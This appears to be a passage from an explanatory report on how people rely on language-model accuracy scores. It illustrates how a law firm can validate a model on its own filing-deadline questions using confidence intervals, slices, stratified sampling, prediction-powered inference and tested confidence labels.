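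Whether people are right to give their own observations so much weight depends on where the stated figure comes from. In a sample of only 20 cases, a model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time. A participant who had read "90%" and then saw 80% therefore had little reason to doubt the stated figure, which came from 500 similar cases. But the lawyer's questions may be very different from those in a benchmark, in which case her own 20 may be a better guide than 500 benchmark questions.

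### Scores that mean nothing

People can also respond to a score that gives them no reason to trust a model. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half of the reviews were fake, and people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, which is close to chance. A simple model was right 87% of the time. People who saw its predictions were right 61.9% of the time, and those who were also told that it was 87% accurate were right 74.6% of the time. They would have reached 87% by accepting every prediction.

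Lai and Tan then told other groups, falsely, that the same model was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Reliance fell only slightly as the figure went down. Even the group that read "50%" followed the model significantly more than people who saw no figure, although a model with that accuracy would be useless for this task. When Lai and Tan added that the model "is correct 5 out of 10 times", reliance fell by about 10%, to a level not significantly different from that of people who saw no figure.

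One explanation is that people take any percentage as a sign that somebody has tested the model, without thinking about what the number means. Consistent with this, participants in the study also followed the model's predictions more when the predictions came with randomly highlighted words. The extra reliance happened to improve their results because the model was actually 87% accurate, but it would not have helped if the model had been no better than chance.

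Yin and colleagues, by contrast, found that stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% had no detectable effect compared with stating none. The tasks may explain the difference. Most people have opinions about dating, while those judging hotel reviews did little better than they would have by guessing and may have welcomed any help. Lai and Tan also had only 80 people in each group, compared with about 200 in each of Yin and colleagues' ten groups.

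People who publish scores could easily improve the wording by writing "5 out of 10" instead of "50%". But Lai and Tan tested this wording only with 50% and 60%, so their results don't show whether "9 out of 10" would help people use a high score properly.

### Understanding the figure

If people simply misunderstand percentages, explaining them better should improve their reliance. He and colleagues tested this with 281 people who decided whether to approve ten loan applications. For each application, participants read details such as the applicant's income and credit history, made a decision, saw a system's advice and could then change their minds. The advice was right for seven of the ten applications.

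One group saw only the advice. A second group also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group read both the accuracy figure and a comparison saying the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against covid, or the punctuality of French trains.

Neither the figure nor the comparison had a detectable effect on how often people followed the advice. People who were familiar with the thing the system was compared to felt they understood the system better, but they did not rely on it more. The group that saw comparisons also made the right decision less often, 48% of the time compared with 54% and 55% in the other groups. He and colleagues suggest the comparisons reminded people that the system could be wrong and made relying on it seem riskier than trusting themselves.

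In a second experiment, 248 people saw all three comparisons in turn. They knew much less about French trains than about weather forecasts or the vaccine, but relied on the system equally in each case.

These results suggest that confusion about percentages is not the main problem, although the evidence is limited. He and colleagues asked people whether they understood the system, but did not test their understanding. They also used only one stated accuracy, 75%, which is close to the 70% that had no detectable effect in the speed-dating experiment. A stated accuracy of 95% might have changed people's behaviour.

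He et al. suspect that participants relied too little on the system because they overrated their own ability. Participants' final decisions were right only 52% of the time, but would have been right 70% of the time if they had accepted all of the system's advice. The speed-dating results fit this explanation, since people relied on the model more after they learned their own accuracy.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. About 40% of Lai and Tan's participants underestimated how well they had done, and only 18% overestimated. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people tend to overestimate AI systems' performance relative to their own. Because He and colleagues did not ask participants to estimate their own accuracy, their explanation remains a guess.

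Participants made about half of their errors by rejecting correct advice (underreliance) and the other half by accepting wrong advice. Because only three of the ten pieces of advice were wrong, this split means that participants' final decisions agreed with about 79% of the wrong advice but only 65% of the correct advice.

This pattern probably arose because the cases were hard. In a pilot study, people without advice were right only 43% of the time, so their first answers would have matched the wrong advice more often than the correct advice. Following the system more would have improved their results, but they could not tell from its 75% accuracy which three pieces of advice to reject.

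In experiments by He and colleagues, participants' general willingness to trust automated systems predicted their reliance better than anything the researchers told them. This willingness correlated with how often they agreed with the advice at 0.28 in the main experiment and 0.15 in the second. Two people who read the same score may therefore rely on a model to different degrees because one trusts automated systems more readily.

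### Scores for other tasks

All of these experiments gave people a score for the task they were doing. The models were classifiers that chose between two answers, and most participants were online workers with little at stake. The lawyer instead sees a score on general knowledge or programming and has to decide what it implies about the model's answers on filing deadlines. Each answer is a paragraph of text that she may accept in part.

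No known experiment has shown people a language model's general scores and then measured how much they relied on it for another task. Experiments with language models usually vary the answers instead. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), for example, showed participants ready-made answers that differed in their explanations, sources and inconsistencies. Other experiments vary the confidence shown with each answer.

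The nearest evidence is about expectations in general. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) asked people how well they expected to do on tasks with a chatbot, such as recreating a target image, and afterwards how well they had done. According to its subtitle, users' evaluations of language models "reflect expectations more than performance". If so, a high general score could make people think a model has helped them when it has not.

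The existing experiments support conflicting predictions about how general scores affect reliance. If a meaningless score of 50% makes people follow a model more, an impressive but irrelevant score could easily do the same. But people who ignored a score of 75% for their own task might also ignore a score for a different one. The claim that benchmark scores cause the public to overrely on language models is therefore plausible but untested.

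### How professionals use scores

People who choose models for a living report using scores more cautiously. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the US who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three on policy. All used benchmarks to compare models, but they differed on whether a better score was enough to act on.

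For the researchers, a comparison with other models was often enough. One said that an academic paper "won't get published" if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. Those who worked on products or policy needed to know whether a model was good enough for a particular use, which they couldn't learn from such a comparison. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not much help in judging which of two people is healthier. A research scientist who worked on products said he got "very nervous" when colleagues thought a benchmark result meant that a model was ready to launch.

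Low scores had more influence than high ones. When a model's score dropped, developers looked for mistakes, sometimes late at night before a release, and one research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A high score rarely settled whether to adopt a model. However, one interviewee, a software developer, had seen people make minor code changes because of a benchmark but had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a model on that basis.

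People have good reason to treat high and low scores differently. Suppose that 30 of 100 models are good enough for some task. On a general benchmark, 95% of the good ones get a high score, but so do half of the other 70, because the benchmark tests only some of what the task requires. Only one or two of the 36 or 37 models with low scores are good enough, so a buyer can safely ignore that whole group. The buyer still has to test the 63 or 64 models with high scores, because only 28 or 29 of them are good enough.

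The interviewees mostly did further testing. Some built their own benchmarks, and one company checked outputs by hand because the differences that mattered to it were too subtle for an automatic score. The software developer said "you basically just need to test it for that task". Several also complained about the public tests. One called some of MMLU's questions "terrible", and another, who worked on medical applications, had found that multiple-choice results did not carry over to the clinic.

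In these interviews, a small group of specialists described how they made decisions in September 2024. Hardy and colleagues found them through professional networks, social media and recommendations from other interviewees. Many of the specialists built or evaluated models themselves. A small law firm that buys a subscription may not have the staff or data to test a model, so it may give published scores more weight than these specialists did.

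### Guessing from examples

Many users never look at a benchmark. They ask a model a few questions and judge from the answers what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such judgments the human generalization function. It gives a person's belief that a model *f* will answer question *x* correctly, after she has seen its answer to another question, *x′*:

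*b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*).

If *b*(*x* | *f*) is what she believed beforehand, the answer to *x′* has changed her belief by

Δ = *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*) − *b*(*x* | *f*).

For instance, the lawyer might think a model has a 70% chance of getting a deadline right in her local court. She then sees it correctly answer a question about a federal deadline and raises her estimate to 85%, so Δ is 15 percentage points. If she instead sees it name the director of a film, Δ is probably zero.

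These beliefs matter because they affect which questions people give to a model. An ordinary benchmark has a fixed mix of questions, in which question *x* has a share *p*(*x*). Let *t* be 1 if the model's answer to a question is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Its accuracy on the benchmark is then

Σ *p*(*x*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

In use, people choose the questions, and their choices depend on what they think the model can do. If *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of question *x* among those that people give to model *f*, its accuracy in use is

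Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

A better model can raise this sum by answering more questions correctly, or lower it if its successes encourage people to give it questions that it gets wrong.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Both answer every arithmetic question correctly, but the narrow model can do nothing else. The broad model can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user quickly sees that the narrow model is only good for arithmetic. But after seeing the broad model solve some hard problems, she assumes it can do all mathematics.

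Suppose she has 100 questions of each kind. Answering a question by hand costs $20, and an unnoticed error costs $100.

| Model and use | Answers accepted | Accuracy in use | Answered by hand | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow model, arithmetic only | 100 | 100% | 200 | $4,000 |
| Broad model, all questions | 300 | 67% | 0 | $10,000 |
| Broad model, all except single-variable calculus | 200 | 100% | 100 | $2,000 |

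The broad model answers every question that the narrow one does and 100 more, but its accuracy in use is lower and it costs the user $6,000 more. If she knew which questions not to ask it, it would cost her $2,000 less than the narrow model.

However, accuracy in use ignores how much of the work the model does. The broad model gets 200 questions right even when the user gives it everything, while the narrow one gets only 100 right. Using the broad model for everything would be cheaper than using the narrow one if an unnoticed error cost less than $40. If each check cost $5, she could also check all 300 of the broad model's answers and redo the 100 wrong ones by hand for $3,500, which is less than the narrow model costs her.

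Vafa and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with almost any pair of models. Suppose one model correctly answers every question that another does, and each gets at least one question right and at least one wrong. There is always some way of choosing questions that makes the weaker model more accurate in use. In an extreme case, people could give the weaker model only a question it gets right and the stronger model only a question it gets wrong. How often such reversals happen depends on how people actually choose questions.

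### How people generalise

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 tasks, 57 from MMLU and 22 from BIG-Bench Hard. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey did not name any model.

In a pilot study with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most answers did not change people's estimates. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and mostly used those pairs in the main survey. The survey is a good source on how people generalise when they do, but it overstates how often they do.

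People's reactions were fairly predictable. On question pairs held back for testing, BERT predicted whether an answer would change people's estimates with an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing. Using only whether the answer was right gave an AUROC of 0.60. Adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised it to 0.69, so people were also responding to what the questions were about.

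Wrong answers influenced people more than right ones. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted that people would revise their estimates 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The difficulty of a question also seemed to matter. A correct answer to a simple question about colours would probably not affect what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong one would make them doubt the model. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people similarly judged a model less accurate if its errors were on easy tasks.

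This would be sensible if the model were a person, because someone who gets simple questions wrong rarely gets hard ones right. But language models do not always find the same things difficult as people do. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly defines a concept such as metaphor but fails to recognise instances of it. Mancoridis and colleagues described this pattern in 2025 and called it "potemkin understanding".

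Vafa and colleagues found similar failures in Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023. It correctly worked out how much of an increase in income people would spend, but got a short arithmetic problem wrong. It kept track of players swapping positions in one football question, but not in another with nearly the same wording. In each case, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

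*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* reports that people expect an AI system's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Correlations between benchmark scores do not justify this expectation, because they show which models are better overall but do not show where a particular model fails.

### Do better models mislead people more?

Vafa and colleagues also compared people's expectations with the actual answers of eight models, from the small Alpaca 7B to GPT-4. All eight are now several generations old. For each pair of questions, BERT's prediction of a person's belief, *b*, received a score of

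*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *y* is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. High confidence therefore earns a good score when the model is right and a poor one when it is wrong. The larger *α* is, the more the wrong answers count. Each value of *α* corresponds to a user who accepts an answer only if she thinks its chance of being right is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). The lawyer's threshold of 95%, from a $5 check and a $100 error, corresponds to an *α* of 19.

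The table gives the results for three of the models, scaled so that a perfect score is 1.

| Model | 50% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

People's expectations matched GPT-4's performance best of all eight models when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, leading people to use them for questions the models get wrong.

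The evidence for this reversal is weak. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca at the 99% threshold is only 0.013, and each score comes from a sample of 500 question pairs. The beliefs were BERT's predictions of what people would think, not the judgments of people who had used these models.

The measure also does not count how often a cautious user would go wrong. At the 99% threshold, it depends almost entirely on how confident people would be that a model will correctly answer the questions it actually gets wrong. The scores imply that this confidence averages about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. A user who demands 99% would reject an answer she thought had a 62% chance of being right. Some individual estimates may have been high enough to mislead her, but the average doesn't show how many.

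The similarity between these two figures is more informative than the difference. People would have given each of the eight models a better than even chance on the questions it got wrong, so seeing one answer did little to help them predict when a model would fail. Vafa and colleagues did not test whether people predict better after seeing many answers, and they expected beliefs to change as people learned more about language models.

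There is no known direct replication with models from 2025 or 2026, and the result could have changed in either direction. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so misplaced confidence would do less harm. But rare errors are harder to discover. Someone who tries five typical questions has a 76% chance of seeing at least one mistake from a model with 75% accuracy, but only a 23% chance from a model with 95% accuracy. The lawyer could easily try a strong model on five deadlines, see five correct answers and learn nothing about which kinds of deadline it gets wrong.

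## When does validation on one's own task restore calibration?

The lawyer can test the model on her own kind of question instead of guessing from a general score. Task-specific validation means running a model on a sample of the cases it will handle and counting how often it is right. This gives her an estimate of *p*, the chance that an answer is right, which she can compare with her threshold for accepting answers unchecked. Getting a usable estimate mostly requires sampling and arithmetic, but it is less certain whether people then rely on the model as much as they should.

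### Setting up the test

Suppose the staff of the lawyer's firm ask a model about filing deadlines several thousand times a year, and the firm wants to know whether they can accept the answers unchecked. It should first write down what counts as an error. A date that is one day late is clearly wrong, but the firm also has to decide how to treat a date that is one day early, a correct date with a wrong explanation, and a reply that refers the user to the court. It makes sense to count early and late dates separately, because an early date may make someone work an unnecessary evening, while a late one may lose the case.

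The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives a similar example in *Best Practice* (2026). An employer that screens job applicants with a model may care more about missing strong candidates or about letting weak ones through. The Network advises evaluators to decide what they are measuring before they run any tests. A firm that decides afterwards can easily excuse the model's mistakes one at a time.

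The firm then needs a random sample of real questions, say 200 from the past year's records, in the words staff typed. If someone picks questions from memory, the sample will contain too many memorable ones. Tidying the wording would also distort the result. In the medical study described earlier, models did far better with complete descriptions than with what people told them.

Each question also needs a reliable answer. Two lawyers could work out each deadline from the rules and settle any differences. They should not see the model's reply first, because someone who has just read a confident wrong date may repeat it. Their answers must be clearly more accurate than the threshold the firm wants to test. If the model is right 97% of the time and the lawyers are wrong on 2% of questions, the model's measured accuracy will be about 95%, and about two in five of its apparent errors will be the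 lawyers' mistakes.

Finally, the firm should run the questions through the product its staff will use, with the same instructions, documents and settings, because these details can change the results considerably. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compares two common prompt styles on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Mixtral-8x7B scored 57% with one style and 81% with the other, while the same change lowered Falcon-7B's score from 40% to 26%. Both models date from 2023, and current ones may be less sensitive to wording, but the firm can only find out by testing its own set-up.

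Official guidance leaves much of this to the firm. The Network's document covers existing automated tests, but not how to build new ones or interpret the results. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced draft guidance on automated benchmark tests in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In August it published a draft framework for organisations that want to build their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a four-stage method.

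### What 194 correct answers out of 200 show

Suppose the model gets 194 of the 200 deadlines right, or 97%. With a $5 check and a $100 error, the firm's threshold is 95%, so the model seems to pass. But a different 200 questions would probably have given a slightly different figure. A confidence interval is a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a rate *p̂* measured on *n* independent cases, the limits of the Wilson interval are

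( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here the interval runs from 93.6% to 98.6%. The true rate could plausibly be on either side of 95%, so the test does not settle whether the model meets the threshold.

The better-known formula, *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), gives 94.6% to 99.4%, which is too optimistic. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the averages of large samples are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

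The formula fails when every answer is right, because it gives an interval of zero width. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it puts the model's accuracy at exactly 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which also takes into account how plausible each accuracy was before the test.

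The Bayesian method also answers the firm's question more directly, by giving the probability that the true rate is below 95%. If every accuracy was equally plausible beforehand, that probability is now about 12%. A firm that cares only about average cost could reasonably stop checking now, because at its best estimate of 96.5% accuracy, an unchecked answer costs about $3.50, which is less than a check. But a firm that has promised its clients at least 95% accuracy needs more evidence. If the model kept getting 97% right, the lower end of the Wilson interval would rise above 95% after about 460 questions. The firm should plan for about 800 questions to have an 80% chance of that result when the true rate is 97%.

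A simpler rule applies when the sample has no errors. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *e* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no errors in 300 cases, the error rate is probably below about 1%. The table gives the exact limits and the largest loss per error at which accepting an answer unchecked would cost no more, on average, than a $5 check.

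| Cases, all answered correctly | Error rate is probably below | Largest acceptable loss per error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $11 |
| 20 | 14% | $36 |
| 60 | 4.9% | $100 |
| 300 | 1.0% | $500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $5,000 |

A model that gets more than four in ten deadlines wrong could still get five in a row right, which might well convince a casual user. Sixty correct answers in a row would be enough to meet the firm's threshold. If a missed deadline cost $5,000, however, the firm would need about 3,000 in a row, and few firms could afford such a test.

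### Related cases, repeated answers and rival models

These calculations treat every case as independent. Questions from the same source, such as one lawsuit, often aren't, because a model that misreads one court order may get every deadline in it wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for shared passages, so the correct interval was about three times as wide.

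If each source provides *m* questions and the results within a source have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the score is larger by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

Suppose the firm's 200 questions come from 20 lawsuits, ten from each, and *ρ* is 0.2. The factor is 2.8, so the 200 questions give about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the interval around 97% widens to roughly 90–99%. Taking one question from each of 200 lawsuits would be much better.

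The correlation between questions from the same source varies widely between tasks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated it at 0.74 for school mathematics problems made from the same template and at about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. Ten questions from each of 20 sources would therefore give about as much information as 26 independent questions for the mathematics problems and 150 for the programming tasks. On the mathematics test, a score from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates and 2.7 points when they came from 100.

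A test with only a few sources can't measure how much the sources differ, so Qiu estimates the correlation from other data. For programming tasks from at least two projects, the results of ten earlier systems usually predicted the increase in spread to within 3%. A firm that has tested an older model could likewise use those results to plan its next test. This works for a typical system, but the correlation differed considerably between systems.

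Asking the same questions again reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the model's own inconsistency. In an example by Miller, with questions spread evenly from very easy to very hard, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. Repetition can't cut it by more than two-thirds in this example, because the rest comes from which questions happened to be in the sample, and reducing that part requires new questions.

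NIST's *New Report* (2026) draws a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The firm needs generalized accuracy because it already has the answers to its 200 test questions and will be asking the model others. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) narrow the interval for generalized accuracy with a statistical model that also estimates each question's difficulty. This model requires more assumptions about the data, though evaluators can check some of them.

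To choose between two products, the firm should give both the same questions and compare their results question by question. Suppose one gets 194 of the 200 right and the other 186, with five questions that both get wrong. If the firm treats the scores as if they came from separate tests, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to 8.3 percentage points, so the products could be equally good. But the products differ on only ten questions, and the higher-scoring one is right on nine of them. Taking this into account narrows the interval to between 0.9 and 7.1 points. Miller calls this gain in precision free because it requires no extra questions.

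### Why slices matter

An average can hide a type of case on which the model is unreliable. Suppose the model gets 98% of routine deadlines right, and these make up nine-tenths of the firm's questions. On the rest, such as those where a holiday or an earlier extension moves the date, it gets only 68% right. Its overall accuracy is then

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%,

exactly on the threshold. As in the earlier example of easy and hard questions, checking only the difficult ones is cheaper than checking all or none, here $2.30 a question instead of $5.

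Evaluators call a group of cases like this a slice. Measuring accuracy by slice can show which answers the firm still needs to check when the overall rate doesn't. Suppose 180 of the 200 test questions were routine, and the model got all of those right and 14 of the other 20. The total is still 194, but the Wilson interval is 97.9% to 100% for the routine questions and 48% to 85% for the others. The firm can stop checking the routine answers and keep checking the others, without labeling any more cases.

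For this to work, staff must be able to recognise the slice before they know whether the answer is right. They can do this with "questions involving a holiday" but not with "questions that confuse the model". The firm should also choose its slices before it sees the results, because anyone who searches for a bad slice afterwards may find one by chance. If a model is right 97% of the time on every kind of question and the firm divides its 200 cases into ten groups of 20, there is a 19% chance that at least one group will contain three or more errors and so appear to have an accuracy of 85% or less. The firm should therefore test any slice that looks bad after such a search on a fresh sample.

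### Getting more from fewer labels

Labelling is usually the part of validation that takes the most work, since someone has to find the correct answer to every sampled question. Sampling the slices at different rates can reduce the number of labels needed. The firm could oversample the difficult questions, then weight each slice by its true share of the work when it calculates overall accuracy. *Neyman allocation*, a classical method that *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) builds on, samples each slice in proportion to its share of cases multiplied by the standard deviation of its results.

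With accuracies of 98% and 68%, this rule gives 146 routine questions and 54 difficult ones. The overall estimate is then about as precise as one from 320 questions drawn at random, and the firm learns more about the slice that worries it. To use this method, the firm must know how common each slice is and roughly how variable its results are. A poor guess about the variability wastes labels without biasing the estimate, but using the wrong share for a slice does bias it.

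Another method adds a large number of machine-scored cases to a small number of labelled ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The machine scorer might be a second language model that judges whether an answer is right. A firm could simply let it mark thousands of answers, but its mistakes would then distort the result. In each of the applications that Angelopoulos and colleagues tried, an interval based on uncorrected machine predictions missed the true value. The correction is to compare the scorer with the human labels where both are available:

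estimate = *H* + *λ*(*M*ᵤ − *M*ₗ).

*H* is the accuracy on the labelled cases according to people. *M*ₗ and *M*ᵤ are the accuracies according to the scorer on the labelled and unlabelled cases, and *λ* is the weight given to the scorer. A scorer that consistently overestimates accuracy raises *M*ₗ and *M*ᵤ equally, so the error cancels out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed *λ*, even when the scorer is biased.

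Suppose the firm has its 200 labelled answers and 2,000 unlabelled ones. On the labelled answers, the scorer rejects three of the 194 correct ones and accepts two of the six wrong ones, so it passes 96.5% of them. It passes 95.5% of the unlabelled answers. The best value of *λ* is about 0.51, and the estimate is

97% + 0.51 × (95.5% − 96.5%) = 96.5%,

with a 95% interval of about 94.6% to 98.4%. This is about as precise as having 300 human labels instead of 200, but it still doesn't settle whether the model's accuracy is above 95%.

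The scorer agrees with the lawyers on 195 of 200 answers, but a scorer that passed every answer would agree with them on 194 and be useless. The saving depends on the correlation between the scorer's verdicts and the lawyers', which is only 0.60 here because the scorer makes almost as many mistakes as the model it is marking. When errors are rare, a scorer has to be very accurate to be of much help.

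The standard method may gain little from a weak scorer. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports only a marginal improvement from it on a set of comparisons in which language models' preferences correlated weakly with people's. The fewer human labels there are, the higher the correlation must be. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for one version of the method: with *n* labels, the correlation must exceed 1/√(*n*/2 − 2), which is about 0.10 for 200 labels and 0.43 for 15. With very few labels, the method can do worse than ignoring the scorer, so the software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15.

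The most important assumption concerns how the firm chooses its cases. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) warns that the method loses its statistical guarantees if the labelled and machine-scored cases do not represent those in actual use. If the firm labels only the answers that staff complained about, it will learn how the scorer behaves on complaints, which may be very different from how it behaves on everything else. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists versions that allow for labels from a non-random sample, but a random sample makes them unnecessary. The firm must also use the same scorer throughout, because a new version may make different mistakes. (Scorers for work without correct answers raise further problems, which come up later.)

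These methods can be combined. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies the correction within each slice, which helps when the scorer is more reliable on some slices than on others. An evaluation can need even fewer questions when many models have already answered the same ones. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses such records to choose the most informative questions for the next model, and matches the precision of random sampling with as little as a fifth of the questions. This suits an organisation that runs the same benchmarks on every new model, but a firm testing its first product has no such records. The method also estimates accuracy on a fixed set of questions, not on new ones.

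### Does better information change what users do?

A validated error rate is of little use if staff ignore it. The speed-dating and loan experiments showed that an overall accuracy figure has at most a modest effect on reliance. It also doesn't identify which answers to check. More detailed information could help with that, and most of the evidence on it concerns confidence labels on individual answers.

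Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice labeled high, medium or low confidence and could change their answers. The advice supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had written it, and it was right for ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had been right about 26% of the time.

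For eight puzzles, the confidence label suited the advice: right advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice low confidence. For seven, the label was misleading, with low confidence on right advice or high confidence on wrong advice. The remaining five were labelled medium confidence. The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the labels were suitable, but by only two points, which was not clearly different from zero, when they were misleading. Fregosi and colleagues also scored how often participants relied on the advice appropriately. The score was 0.47 with suitable labels and 0.25 with misleading ones.

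The study is good evidence that people respond to confidence labels, but much weaker evidence that they can tell good labels from bad ones. Someone who follows confident advice and ignores hesitant advice will do well on the first set of puzzles and badly on the second without noticing any difference between them. The label was a correct guide in only eight of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, little better than a coin toss, but it still influenced participants.

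Participants rated the advice with suitable labels as slightly more useful, at 2.21 versus 2.09 on a four-point scale. Fregosi and colleagues think participants may have sensed when confidence and correctness did not match. But the two sets contained different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so the puzzles could explain such a small difference. Confidence level made a larger difference, with ratings of 2.48 for high-confidence advice and 1.87 for low-confidence advice.

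A firm should therefore validate confidence labels before showing them to anyone. Suppose that, in the test of 200 deadlines, the model had got 149 of its 150 high-confidence answers right, but only 45 of the other 50. Staff could then accept the high-confidence answers and check the rest. If the model had instead been right 97% of the time at both confidence levels, the labels would not help staff decide which answers to check, and the firm would do better to hide them.

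The wording of a language model's answer conveys confidence even without a confidence label. Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people in the US to judge how likely a model's answers to MMLU questions were to be correct (UC Irvine, 2025). Participants consistently overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its ordinary answers and explanations. Steyvers calls the difference between what models know and what people think they know the calibration gap. He also describes a discrimination gap in how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones.

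Changing the wording to match the model's internal confidence, ranging from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", narrowed both gaps. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The study measured what people believed about the answers, not whether they acted on them. Such wording also helps only if the model's internal confidence predicts whether its answers are correct, which a firm would have to test on its own questions.

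Accurate confidence does not always produce the best decisions. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which overstating a system's confidence sometimes improved people's accuracy, perhaps by offsetting their reluctance to follow good advice. But a firm that exaggerates confidence has to know whether its staff rely on the system too little or too much, and it risks making them accept more wrong answers.

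General efforts to make people more careful have been less successful. In a randomised online experiment, 400 people answered law-school admission questions or estimated quantities from images, with advice from a language model. The researchers modified the advice with one of three interventions meant to improve reliance. The interventions reduced overreliance but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. This would be expected if people became more suspicious of all advice and so rejected more of the correct answers too. In some situations, participants also became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

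No participants in these experiments learned in advance which kinds of question a model gets wrong, as the firm would from its slices. In principle, telling people this should help more than a general warning, because it addresses discrimination loss, the harm from following a model on the wrong cases. People can also follow an instruction such as "check every deadline that involves a holiday" without having to judge probabilities. But there is little direct evidence that users of language models would follow such advice, or keep following it after the model had answered several holiday questions correctly.

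The firm can avoid some of this uncertainty by having its software send questions about holidays straight to a second person. How those questions are handled then depends less on how each employee interprets a percentage. The second person can still approve the answers without reading them, so the firm would have to audit a few of that person's checks.

### When the test is worth running

Validation is worthwhile only if it saves more than it costs. In the example with two slices, the model made no errors on 180 routine questions, so the firm might estimate the model's error rate on such questions at about 0.5%. Accepting the routine answers and checking the others would cost about $1 a question on average, compared with $5 for checking everything. If two lawyers each spend $20 worth of time answering each of the 200 test questions, the test costs $8,000, which the firm recovers after about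 2,000 questions. A firm with several thousand questions a year would recover the cost within months, while one with a hundred would do better to check every answer.

A cheaper approach is to start by checking every answer and recording the results. Each check also provides a label, so after a few months the firm has its sample at almost no extra cost. These labels are less reliable because the checker has seen the model's answer, so a second lawyer should work out some deadlines independently.

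The evidence supports using such a test to decide whether to rely on a model for a whole kind of task, provided that the cases come from actual use, the answers are reliable and the interval lies clearly on one side of the threshold. It supports decisions about individual answers only if staff can identify the risky ones beforehand, from the type of question or from confidence labels that the firm has tested. If the model answers 97% of the test cases correctly but staff can't tell which answers are likely to be wrong, the firm must either check everything or accept some errors. Even that choice is sound only while the product and the questions stay similar to those in the test.

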